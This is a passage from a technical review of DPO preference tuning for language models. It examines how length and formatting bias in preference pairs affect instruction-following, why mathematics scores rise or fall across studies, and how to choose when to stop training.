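Size-based pairs do not always hurt precision. When Geng and colleagues tuned Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers over a 1.5-billion-parameter one's, IFEval rose from 71.3 to 78.6 and AlpacaEval from 12.2 to 36.1. With OLMo-2-7B-SFT, IFEval rose from 66.5 to 71.5. Both models started well below Olmo 3's development model, so they had more room to improve, but the pairs and prompts also differed.

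### One pair of generators or many

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026) compares data sources more systematically. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues began with an OLMo 2 dataset in which many models wrote the answers and a judge model labelled them. They kept the prompts but had a single pair of models write new answers, and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred. Each run lasted 1,000 updates of 128 answer pairs.

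They tried five such pairs. The table averages the IFEval changes over the four models that they trained on every dataset.

| Source of the answers | Preferred answer is longer | Median length difference (characters) | Average change in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, with a judge | 55% | 64 | +9.5 |
| OLMo 2, 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | +4.7 |
| OLMo 2, 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | +1.8 |
| Gemma 2, 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | +1.0 |
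| Qwen3, 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3, 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | −0.3 |

The judged data did best by a wide margin. Among the single pairs, the two without a bias towards longer answers produced the largest IFEval gains. Six datasets are too few to show that length caused the difference. A fifth trained model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, also does not fit the pattern, since it gained 7.8 points from the judged data but lost slightly with both OLMo 2 pairs and gained slightly with both Qwen3 pairs.

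Curci and colleagues explain the weakness of single pairs with a short calculation. Suppose the larger model's answers have some feature with probability $p_c$ and the smaller model's with probability $p_r$, independently of each other. Someone who guesses that the answer with the feature is the preferred one, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it, is right with probability

$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

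In the Gemma 2 pair, the 27-billion-parameter model fully satisfies 77.5% of IFEval prompts and the 9-billion-parameter model satisfies 73.0%. On such prompts, whether a response obeys the constraints would therefore predict the preference label only 52% of the time, while length predicts it 87% of the time across the dataset. A model trained with DPO can lower its loss much faster by learning to write longer answers than by learning to obey constraints. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not correct this imbalance.

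The training records are consistent with this account. Models predicted the labels about 27% more accurately in single-pair data than in the judged data, yet their benchmark scores improved less. Formatting can also reveal the label. In one case, a simple classifier perfectly separated two generators' solutions to GSM8K problems using features such as bold text and bullet points, but not length.

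Harder optimisation made performance worse. With single-pair data, the highest learning rate in the original sweep, $10^{-6}$, often reduced performance substantially, and the best results frequently came at a tenth of that rate. The changes in the table come from the better settings, so they understate the damage that poorly chosen settings can do.

Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, restored much of the gain, raising IFEval by an average of 6.6 points for the same four models. Curci and colleagues attribute this to diversity, since no single habit then marks the preferred answer throughout the dataset. However, they ranked the nine models partly by IFEval score. The models that wrote the preferred answers scored about 30 percentage points higher on IFEval, on average, than those that wrote the rejected ones, so the labels also carried far more information about instruction-following.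 The experiment does not separate the effect of this information from that of diversity.

### How a preference for length breaks constraints

Length is the best-documented feature that can raise judged quality while harming precision. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which compares model judges' rankings of answers to the same medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Longer answers may partly deserve their better ranks, since they can contain more useful information. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer yet tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria.

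Preference data inherits this bias. Before filtering, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of Olmo 3's size-based pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs. Because these figures are so close, length alone is unlikely to explain why the size-based pairs harmed IFEval scores more.

DPO can push a formatting habit far beyond anything in the data. In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer answers with three bold section headings over answers with two. These pairs favoured more headings but set no upper limit. The original model wrote about six headings per answer, and the tuned model wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Fine-tuning directly on the three-heading answers instead reduced the number to about four.

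Longer answers make some constraints harder to meet and others easier. A 50-word limit becomes harder to meet, as do rules that apply to every sentence. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a forbidden word, a 10-sentence answer avoids the word about 90% of the time, and a 40-sentence answer about 67%. Requirements to write at least 300 words or to mention a keyword become easier to meet. An overall IFEval score combines these effects, so it can stay flat while compliance with particular constraints falls.

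*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) examines only upper limits on length. The researchers added a maximum length to 802 AlpacaEval prompts, equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. They trained four Llama models with standard DPO, after first putting the two base models through supervised fine-tuning. In 59% of the 3,200 DPO training pairs, the preferred answer was longer by at least ten words.

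For a second version, the team added copies of the same pairs with length limits in the prompts. When the longer answer was preferred, one copy had a limit that both answers met, and the label stayed the same. Another copy had a limit between the two lengths, so the shorter answer became the preferred one. The table gives the share of answers that exceeded the limit.

| Starting model | Before DPO | After ordinary DPO | After DPO with length limits in the data |
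|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 62.6% | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 28.2% | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 71.6% | 58.1% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 7.0% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

Ordinary DPO did not reliably increase violations. In the Llama 2 chat model it nearly halved them, because the answers became shorter. A mild bias towards length in the data is therefore not enough to predict the effect of tuning, which also depends on how the model behaved beforehand.

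The second version almost eliminated violations in every model. On ordinary prompts, length-corrected AlpacaEval scores for response quality were higher than after ordinary DPO for three models and about three points lower for the Llama 2 chat model. Both versions used the same loss function, so the improvement came from pairs whose labels depended on the length limit.

Answer length also affects AlpacaEval win rates, even after the benchmark corrects for it. When the same researchers asked one of their tuned models for answers of different lengths, its corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29%. A change of a few points during preference tuning can therefore reflect a change in typical answer length as much as a change in quality.

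## What happens to mathematical reasoning?

Preference tuning has lowered some models' scores on a mathematics benchmark by more than 20 points and raised others' by about as much. The largest losses come from 2024 experiments with chat preferences, and the largest gains from the Olmo 3 models of late 2025. The same dataset has lowered mathematics scores in one study and raised them in another, so the training data alone does not explain the difference.

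### Losses after tuning on chat preferences

In 2024, a loss in mathematical ability looked like a normal consequence of making a better chat model. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) proposed a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and compared it with eight other methods. All nine used prompts from UltraFeedback, the general chat dataset. In two "Base" settings, the researchers fine-tuned a base model on example conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback's own pairs. In two "Instruct" settings, they generated five answers to each prompt with a finished chat model and used a ranking model to pick the best and the worst. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved before preference tuning and after one pass through the pairs.

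| Method | Mistral 7B, Base | Mistral 7B, Instruct | Llama 3 8B, Base | Llama 3 8B, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| R-DPO | 18.1 | 37.0 | 39.3 | 43.9 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| RRHF | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 |
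| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

Accuracy fell in 29 of the 36 runs. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Many of the changes in the Mistral Instruct column could therefore be noise, but the falls of 10 to 25 points in the Llama Instruct column are too large to be. DPO lowered that model's GSM8K score by 19 points while raising its length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 26.0 to 40.3. The model did not get worse at everything, since its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed (67.1 to 66.9).

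The effect on mathematical reasoning varied widely between methods and between models. KTO raised the score by 10 points on one model and lowered it by 12 on another, while IPO lowered it by between 1 and 24 points. The pattern is clearest for the two Llama models. RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO, which also train the model to reproduce the preferred answers, lowered their scores by at most about 4 points, and the other five methods lowered them by between 7 and 25.

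Meng and colleagues suggested but did not test several reasons for the losses: the choice of training data, the training settings, and a mismatch between the chat format used in training and the test format. They also pointed to likelihood displacement, which tends to occur when worked solutions are nearly identical.

### A loss with mathematics pairs

A lack of mathematics in the preference data cannot explain every loss. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) built their preference pairs from GSM8K questions, and DPO still lowered GSM8K accuracy. They chose questions that the model often got wrong, collected solutions from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and kept only the correct ones. They first used these solutions for supervised fine-tuning, then paired them with new answers from the fine-tuned model for DPO.

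| Training | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 5.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.3 | 50.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then the bilevel method | 49.3 | 54.4 |

DPO lowered the Qwen model's score by 8.9 points, more than fine-tuning had raised it. The Llama model lost 0.9 points, which is within the noise. The team's own "bilevel" method fits the model to the correct solutions in an inner problem, and in an outer problem applies the DPO loss with a penalty that keeps the model close to that fit. This method raised both models above their fine-tuned scores. Preference training on these questions can therefore help, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the bilevel runs also used a higher learning rate and a different split of the model's parameters.

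This was a harsh test of DPO. The runs made three passes through the pairs with only four pairs per update, whereas Meng and colleagues made one pass with 128 pairs per update. The models had also just trained for three passes on the correct solutions, so those solutions probably had a very high likelihood before DPO began, which makes displacement easier.

In a demonstration on the same Qwen model, the preferred answer's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. In another demonstration, Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to the single question "11 × 12 = ?", took the five most probable correct ones as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected, and tracked the probabilities during DPO. The preferred answers became more probable and the rejected ones less probable, as intended. But the answer that had been most probable before DPO also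 became more probable, although it was in neither group. If a model's most probable answer is wrong, this kind of training can therefore reinforce the mistake.

### Gains in Olmo 3

The DPO stage of Olmo 3 raised 15 of the 16 mathematics scores below. OMEGA is a collection of problems on which most of these models score much lower than on MATH.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
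| 7B Instruct | 65.1 → 79.6 | 6.7 → 23.5 | 7.2 → 20.4 | 14.4 → 22.8 |
| 32B Instruct | 74.4 → 86.6 | 12.7 → 35.2 | 8.2 → 23.3 | 15.5 → 33.3 |
| 7B Think | 94.4 → 92.4 | 69.6 → 74.6 | 57.6 → 62.7 | 37.8 → 40.5 |
| 32B Think | 95.6 → 95.9 | 73.5 → 76.0 | 66.2 → 70.7 | 43.1 → 45.2 |

The AIME scores average 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the typical variation between repeated evaluations to about half a point. Chance in sampling answers is therefore unlikely to explain the Think models' gains of 2.5 to 5 points. It is also unlikely to explain the 7B Think model's loss of 2 points on MATH, where repeated evaluations typically differ by a quarter of a point.

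The Instruct models had more room to improve, and they may have been recovering an ability they already had. The Olmo 3 team built the Instruct models on top of the fine-tuned Think models. The 7B Think model solved 94.4% of MATH problems before its DPO stage, but after further fine-tuning on direct answers, the 7B Instruct model solved 65.1%. DPO then recovered about half of the difference.

The 7B Think model trained with DPO solved more AIME problems than the fine-tuned one, even when each had up to 32 attempts per problem and needed only one to be right. So besides making the model pick its best solution more reliably, DPO enabled it to solve some problems that it previously couldn't solve within 32 attempts.

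### The same dataset with the opposite result

Olmo 3 improved after training on pairs designed for a broad range of skills, but Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, found gains with ordinary public datasets as well. They trained eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five preference datasets, keeping each model's training settings the same across datasets. The table shows two of the models, both fine-tuned beforehand on the examples published with Tülu 3.

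| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B: MATH | Qwen2.5 7B: GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.2 | 12.1 | 71.3 | 36.2 |
| TuluDPO (general) | 79.5 | 22.7 | 76.8 | 43.1 |
| ORPO mix (general) | 82.0 | 20.4 | 77.3 | 41.9 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | 78.5 | 18.8 | 74.9 | 39.2 |
| HelpSteer (chat) | 76.9 | 14.9 | 71.9 | 37.7 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 76.4 | 15.1 | 72.2 | 36.3 |

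Across eight models, GSM8K accuracy rose in 38 of the 40 combinations, and both exceptions came from the code-only dataset. UltraFeedback raised GSM8K accuracy in every model. In the two Base settings of 2024, DPO on UltraFeedback had lowered it by 6 and 8 points.

The amount of training does not obviously explain the reversal. For models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, both teams made one pass through the pairs, with 128 pairs per update and learning rates in the same range. However, only Djuhera and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its length, so that a long answer does not produce a larger update just because it has more tokens. Their starting models also differed, since Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples include many worked mathematics problems, whereas the 2024 Base models were trained on general conversations. Earlier training on worked solutions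 may make a model more likely to keep writing them during preference tuning.

Practice cannot fully explain the reversal, because Llama 3 Instruct was already good at GSM8K and still lost 19 points. The studies also differ in that this model trained on its own answers, ranked by another model. Neither study varied the loss, the starting model and the source of the answers separately, so the cause of the reversal is still unknown.

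### Correctness of the preferred answers

Gains in mathematics may come from preferred answers being correct more often than rejected ones, but correct preferred answers are not enough to guarantee a gain. In the pairs for Olmo 3's Think models, the preferred answers were more often correct, since they came from a model that scores 80% on AIME 2024 and the rejected answers came from one that scores 11%. Jian and colleagues started from verified solutions, and performance in mathematics still fell.

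They may not be necessary either. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on Nemotron-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. They built four preference datasets from one set of 3,500 mathematics problems, using solutions by a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. Each dataset used a different pairing of preferred and rejected solutions: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct.

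Training on each of the four datasets raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The dataset that preferred correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, but the one with those labels reversed also raised accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer.

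The result from reversed labels fits that conclusion poorly, since a solution that ends in a wrong answer will usually contain the worse reasoning too. An effect common to all four datasets, such as a change in the length or layout of solutions, would explain the result more easily. Noise might also explain it, because the gains are only 0.8 to 1.9 points and come from a single model. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that DPO on mathematics works mainly by teaching the model which answers are right.

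Other experiments in the same study support Geng and colleagues' weaker claim that the preferred answers need not be better than what the model already writes. Some preference pairs always ranked a 7-billion-parameter model's solution above a 3-billion-parameter model's, without any check of the answers. Training on these pairs improved Nemotron-8B about as much as training on verified pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse.

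The Olmo 3 team saw the same contrast in a development version of its 7B Think model. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered the AIME 2025 score from 58.8 to 52.8, while DPO on the preference pairs raised it to 66.3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate a solution's weaknesses along with its strengths, whereas DPO can use the difference between a decent solution and a poor one.

A larger difference between preferred and rejected solutions did not bring a larger gain in mathematics, however. Lee and colleagues kept the 3-billion-parameter model as the source of rejected solutions and took preferred solutions from models with up to 49 billion parameters. A judge model rated how well each step followed from the last on a five-point scale, and the preferred solutions' average lead over the rejected ones grew from 0.96 to 2.08. Accuracy on mathematics barely changed, although scores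 on science and coding tests kept improving. The researchers suspect that Nemotron-8B was already too good at mathematics to gain much more, which would also fit the modest gains of Olmo 3's Think models.

### Mathematics in the pairs

Preference pairs about mathematics seem to make gains larger, but leaving them out does not by itself cause a loss. In the five-dataset comparison, GSM8K accuracy rose by an average of 6.3 points across the eight models with TuluDPO, 3.0 with HelpSteer and 0.9 with the code-only pairs. The ORPO mix, in which 29% of the prompts are mathematical, gave the two models in the table their highest GSM8K scores. But the code-only pairs never lowered any model's score by more than 2 points, and they raised the Llama model's MATH score from 12.1 to 15.1. A shortage of mathematics therefore does not fully explain the large losses of 2024.

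The topic of a prompt also doesn't reliably predict what a model will learn from it. About 10% of the prompts in Olmo 3's Instruct pairs are mathematical, yet mathematics scores improved more than most others. When the team added more coding prompts, scores on coding tests fell. The model learns from how the two answers in a pair differ, so it learns little from a mathematics prompt if both answers solve it equally well.

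Selecting preference pairs by quality can improve mathematical reasoning without adding more pairs. Djuhera and colleagues report that an independent reward model's scores matched only 70–80% of the labels in the four datasets not restricted to code. They combined all five datasets, dropped pairs whose labels did not match the scores, and mostly kept well-written prompts and highly rated answers. The resulting dataset was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but all eight models scored 1.3 to 5.9 points higher on GSM8K when trained on it. The filters also changed the mix of topics, so cleaner labels may account for only part of the improvement.

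### Model size

Model size may affect how DPO changes mathematical performance under a fixed recipe, but the recipes differ too much for size to explain why some studies report gains and others losses. Of the two small models, the 0.5-billion-parameter model lost 8.9 points and the 1-billion-parameter model lost 0.9. This could mean that DPO harms mathematics less as models grow, but the two models come from different families, with different original training. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 13 points on GSM8K from TuluDPO, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter version. Most of the large losses recorded here were in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in the 2024 results.

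### Answer format

A change in formatting can also look like a change in mathematical ability. Olmo 3 reports an extreme case from before any preference tuning. When the training text included the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the model began to print those markers in its answers, and GSM8K accuracy dropped from 49.4% to zero. With the same chat layout written in ordinary text, accuracy was 46.0%. Olmo 3 attributes the drop mainly to the scoring program's failure to read the answers.

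Some of the scores above look suspicious for the same reason. RRHF cut the Mistral Base model's GSM8K accuracy from 28.1% to 4.8% but lowered its general-knowledge score by less than 3 points. The Llama 3.2 model went from 5.1% to 50.5% after fine-tuning on worked solutions, which seems too large a gain to come from better arithmetic alone, given only a few examples per question. In both cases, the model probably changed how it presented its answers as well as how it solved the problems.

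Answer format is unlikely to explain Olmo 3's gains, because its mathematics tests use flexible matching, which accepts a correct answer in more than one form. Format could explain part of the 2024 losses, because the test prompt showed the model five worked examples, and a model tuned towards conversational answers may have stopped copying their layout. If accuracy recovered when the saved answers were rescored with a more tolerant program, that would show the model had lost only the expected format, not its reasoning ability.

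### Answer length and the Olmo 3 filter

Longer answers can improve mathematics scores because they leave room for more steps. This effect should be strongest in the Olmo 3 Instruct models, and stronger on hard tests such as AIME than on GSM8K. The Think models already wrote long solutions before DPO and gained less from it.

More direct evidence comes from the 100-token length filter on Olmo 3's Instruct chat pairs, which shortened the tuned models' answers and lowered their AIME and MATH scores after DPO. The filter did not apply to pairs made from mathematics prompts, so without it the models had apparently been learning from chat to write longer answers in general, including in mathematics. The Instruct scores in the table come from models trained with the filter, so unfiltered data would have shown larger gains.

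The team used the filter anyway, because its members almost always preferred the shorter answers in informal tests. The filter helped in the next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Models that started from the filtered DPO version improved more steadily on most benchmarks and ended up better. Those that started from the unfiltered version scored higher at first but tended to become unstable or get worse earlier.

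The team explains the 7B model's result by noting that reinforcement learning capped each answer at about 8,000 tokens, so a more concise model could fit more useful reasoning under the cap. This remains a conjecture, and it might not hold with a much higher cap. But the result is a reason not to choose a DPO model by its mathematics score alone when more training will follow, since part of that score may depend on answers longer than the next stage allows.

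### Accuracy during training

The 2024 results, the bilevel study's scores, the five-dataset comparison and the Olmo 3 table compare accuracy only before and after preference tuning, so they cannot show whether it peaked in between. The 2024 losses look more like an alignment tax than over-optimisation, because the preference pairs mostly rewarded good chat answers. Over-optimisation is more plausible in the bilevel study, where the pairs were about GSM8K itself. The log-probabilities that Jian and colleagues tracked during training rose and then fell, but a preferred answer can lose probability while accuracy improves.

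Two experiments, Olmo 3's dataset-size sweep and one by Lee and colleagues, varied the amount of preference data. Lee and colleagues trained separate models on the 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 pairs whose answers differed most in reasoning quality, and on all 16,500 pairs. The best choice of 1,000 pairs improved accuracy on hard mathematics problems by 2.3 points. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy was within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full set. The early gains suggest that a short run captures most of the benefit. However, each larger set also added pairs whose answers differed less, so the plateau may reflect weaker data as well as longer training.

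Mathematics scores did not peak and then fall in either experiment, and in the Olmo 3 sweep AIME scores were still rising after AlpacaEval scores had peaked. A developer who stops when AlpacaEval is highest may therefore miss part of the gain on AIME.

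## Does stopping early help, and how can one tell when to stop?

Stopping early helps when preference tuning makes a model better and then worse, because it keeps the best version the run produced. Getting a better model than that requires better data, a better preference proxy or a different method. It is also hard to tell when the model is at its best, because the statistics that training produces automatically are mostly poor indicators of that point.

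### What a badly timed stop costs

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning gives an idea of how exact the timing has to be. Let $x$ be the square root of the KL divergence, divided by its value at the peak. Substituting $d = x\,d^*$ into $d\,(a - b\log d)$ gives the gain as a share of the best possible gain:

$$\frac{R}{R^*} = x\,(1 - \log x)$$

The coefficients cancel, so this share is the same for a good reward model and a bad one. In runs without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to training steps, so $x$ is also roughly the number of steps taken divided by the best number of steps.

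| Steps, relative to the best number | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best gain | 85% | 98% | 100% | 98% | 89% | 61% | 2% |

Stopping 20% too early or too late hardly matters. Training for half the best number of steps loses 15% of the gain and saves half the computation, while training for twice as long loses 39%. A developer who is unsure should therefore err towards stopping early. The case for this is even stronger under the quadratic in $d$, which fitted the Pythia models' DPO results about as well. Under that formula, stopping at half the best distance keeps 75% of the gain, while continuing to twice the best distance keeps none.

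### Ways to limit training

Developers can limit training with fewer updates, fewer preference pairs or a lower learning rate, or by stopping when the KL divergence reaches a set value, but these methods are not interchangeable.

Saving snapshots during one long run takes the least compute, but a snapshot from the middle of a run differs from a finished short run because the learning rate usually changes over time. For example, if the rate rises steadily for the first 10% of updates and then falls steadily to zero, the sum of the learning rates over all updates reaches 72% of its final value by the halfway point. A separate run on half the pairs, with the same maximum rate, would reach only 50% of that value and would finish with very small updates. Training separately on different numbers of pairs requires a full run for each number, but each run produces a finished model.

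The effect of shortening a run also depends on β. In Kruzhilov's model of DPO, training on a pair effectively ends once the push falls below a tolerance, which is higher for shorter runs. Doubling the tolerance from his estimate of 0.0006 narrows the predicted gap between the two answers from 51 to 44 nats at β = 0.1 and from 275 to 199 nats at β = 0.01. At β = 0.002, the gap drops from 424 nats to zero because the push is below the doubled tolerance from the start. A stopping point that works at one β may therefore be much too early or too late at another.

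KL divergence measures the change in the model directly, so a limit on it does not depend on the learning rate or batch size. Such a limit may also carry over better from a small model to a large one, since the models of two sizes that Gao and colleagues tested peaked at almost the same KL divergence. That evidence is thin and may not apply to DPO, where the smallest Pythia model declined much sooner than the larger ones.

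### How the Olmo 3 team chose

Ettinger and colleagues treated the number of preference pairs as a setting to tune. The team varied the number of pairs and the learning rate, kept the other settings fixed, and picked candidates by their scores on a suite of development benchmarks. These are the settings it chose for three of the models:

| Model | Preference pairs | Updates | Maximum learning rate |
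|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 150,000 | about 1,170 | 0.00000008 |
| 32B Think | 200,000 | about 1,560 | 0.00000007 |
| 7B Instruct | 260,000 | about 2,030 | 0.000001 |

The two 7B runs used the same loss, β and batch size, but the Instruct run's total learning rate was about 22 times as high. The right amount of training therefore depends on more than model size. It probably depends on the data too, since the Instruct run used 260,000 mixed pairs, while AlpacaEval scores in the dataset-size sweep peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 size-based pairs.

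The average over a suite is a much steadier guide than any one benchmark. The team evaluated 14 models three times each, and the standard deviation of a model's score across repeats averaged 1.24 points on AlpacaEval and 0.88 on IFEval. If errors on different benchmarks are independent, the mean of the 14 benchmarks the team listed has a standard deviation of only about 0.18 points. Among ten equally good candidates, the one with the highest AlpacaEval score would appear about 1.9 points better than it is, while the one with the highest mean would appear only 0.3 points better. Differences between training runs would add to both figures.

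The team chose between candidate models using both benchmark scores and "vibe tests", in which it read each candidate's answers to a set of questions. For the Instruct models, it tried several limits on the difference in length between paired answers, found the best checkpoint under each limit, and chose among these checkpoints using the vibe tests and a comparison of performance with answer length. It then took two DPO candidates into reinforcement learning, one with the best average score and one with a slightly lower score but better vibe-test results. This was sensible, since the DPO model with the best scores is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

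The procedure is expensive. Evaluation took 10–20% of the computing budget while the team was developing its 7B recipe.

### The theory behind early stopping

Ettinger and colleagues cite two theoretical papers in support of early stopping. One is the delta-learning paper by Geng and colleagues, who studied a much simpler problem than language modelling. A *student* classifies random points, drawn from a normal distribution in many dimensions, into two groups. The correct group depends on which side of a flat boundary the point lies, and a hidden vector θ* defines that boundary. The student is a vector too, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*:

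$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{angle}}{\pi}$$

Two *teachers*, one more accurate than the other, label each point. Training raises the student's probability of giving the stronger teacher's label and lowers its probability of giving the weaker teacher's. The average update always points along $v = \theta_c - \theta_r$, where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the parameter vectors of the stronger and weaker teachers, both scaled to length one. The student therefore moves in a straight line from its starting point $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ grows with the learning rate times the number of updates.

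The direction $v$ points partly towards θ*, because the stronger teacher is closer to it, and partly along the teachers' errors. A short move along $v$ can improve the student, but in a long one $v$ outweighs what the student knew at the start. The table shows the effect on a student with 80% accuracy and a parameter vector of length one, when the teachers have accuracies of 70% and 60%. The calculation assumes that the three models' errors are at right angles, which is nearly true of random errors in many dimensions.

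| λ | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 1 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy | 80.0% | 80.2% | 80.0% | 76.6% | 71.2% | 57.0% |

The student briefly becomes more accurate, although both teachers are worse than it is. By λ = 0.16 it has lost the gain, and in the end it is worse than either teacher. This decline can happen even when every update uses new data.

Geng and colleagues' theorem covers only the improvement, guaranteeing with high probability that the student is better after a specified amount of training if the useful part of $v$ outweighs the harmful part. With the accuracies in this example and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs meet that condition. The amount of training depends on the angles to θ*, which are unknown in practice, so developers cannot use the theorem to decide when to stop.

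The loss in this model doesn't use a reference model, and its push to separate the two answers never weakens. DPO's push weakens as the answers separate, so this kind of decline should be slower in DPO.

The other theoretical source is the 2023 paper by Azar and colleagues that introduced IPO. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* summarises the argument, DPO does not effectively enforce its KL constraint, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows. A single pair that always has the same label illustrates this. Let $u$ be the gap in implicit reward, and suppose each update widens it in proportion to DPO's remaining push, $1/(1+e^u)$. The number of updates needed to reach a given gap is then proportional to

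$$u + e^u - 1$$

Reaching a gap of 4 takes about 21 times as many updates as reaching a gap of 1. The growth slows sharply but never stops, whatever the value of β, so the length of training determines how large the gap becomes. This explains why the stopping point matters in DPO, but it does not prove that quality must eventually fall.

### Loss, accuracy and likelihood as warning signs

The Pythia experiments found no link between lower loss and a better model in preference tuning, though the two usually go together in ordinary language-model training. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking answer pairs had much relation to win rate. For IPO, accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both.

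This is probably because both statistics describe the answers in the dataset, while the win rate depends on what the model now writes. Answer length is measured on the model's own output, but it is not a reliable signal either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* cites work by Park and colleagues in which DPO models' answers kept getting longer after their win rates had stopped improving.

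The likelihood of the preferred answers is more informative but harder to interpret, since win rates in the Pythia runs rose and then declined as this likelihood fell. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's, trying six regularisation strengths for each, and took measurements every 50 steps. They used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

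Results tended to be best when the preferred and rejected answers had intermediate likelihoods. A very large gap between the two likelihoods often came with worse answers, especially in DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. But to find the best intermediate value, a developer has to measure quality on both sides of it.

A simpler rule is to check whether the preferred answers are still more likely than under the reference model. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026), this was the best guide to choosing a checkpoint, more useful than the gap between preferred and rejected answers or the accuracy at ranking them. The paper compared 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training steps for models acting as customer-service agents that call software tools. One combination improved results on airline, retail and banking tasks, while another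 reduced the banking score to 0.01.

This rule would have rejected Pythia models that were still improving. Differences between the tasks probably explain the conflict, because likelihood displacement does more harm when few answers are correct, as with tool calls. The rule also needs testing on new runs, because it was derived from the same 16 settings it classifies.

### Entropy as a warning sign

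Shi and colleagues propose two further signs, both based on the probabilities of the next token. One is a fall in *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the ten most likely tokens. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and training lowers the probability of the preferred answer's token from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. The entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, then falls back to 0.47 as the other token becomes the more likely one.

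In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose and then fell, and its turning point often coincided with that of the win probability. In the hinge-loss runs, entropy kept rising even as quality declined, but the other proposed sign appeared: a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. Such a fall makes unlikely tokens more common. If the model samples from its full distribution and that total drops from 99.9% to 99% at every position, the chance that a 200-token answer contains at least one token from outside the top ten rises from 18% to 87%.

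These signs are promising because they need no judge model. The evidence for them is that the curves turn at similar points, but a stopping rule would also need a known false-alarm rate. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold. A fixed threshold could easily fail, since entropy starts low, rises and then falls. Looking for a sustained fall from the highest value so far would be safer. That signal comes after the peak, but a developer who has saved snapshots can go back to an earlier one.

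### When abilities peak at different points

No warning sign can identify the best stopping point if different abilities peak at different times. Two runs described earlier show the problem.

| Run | Ability | Best point observed |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, number of DPO pairs | Judged chat quality and logic puzzles | About 75,000–100,000 pairs |
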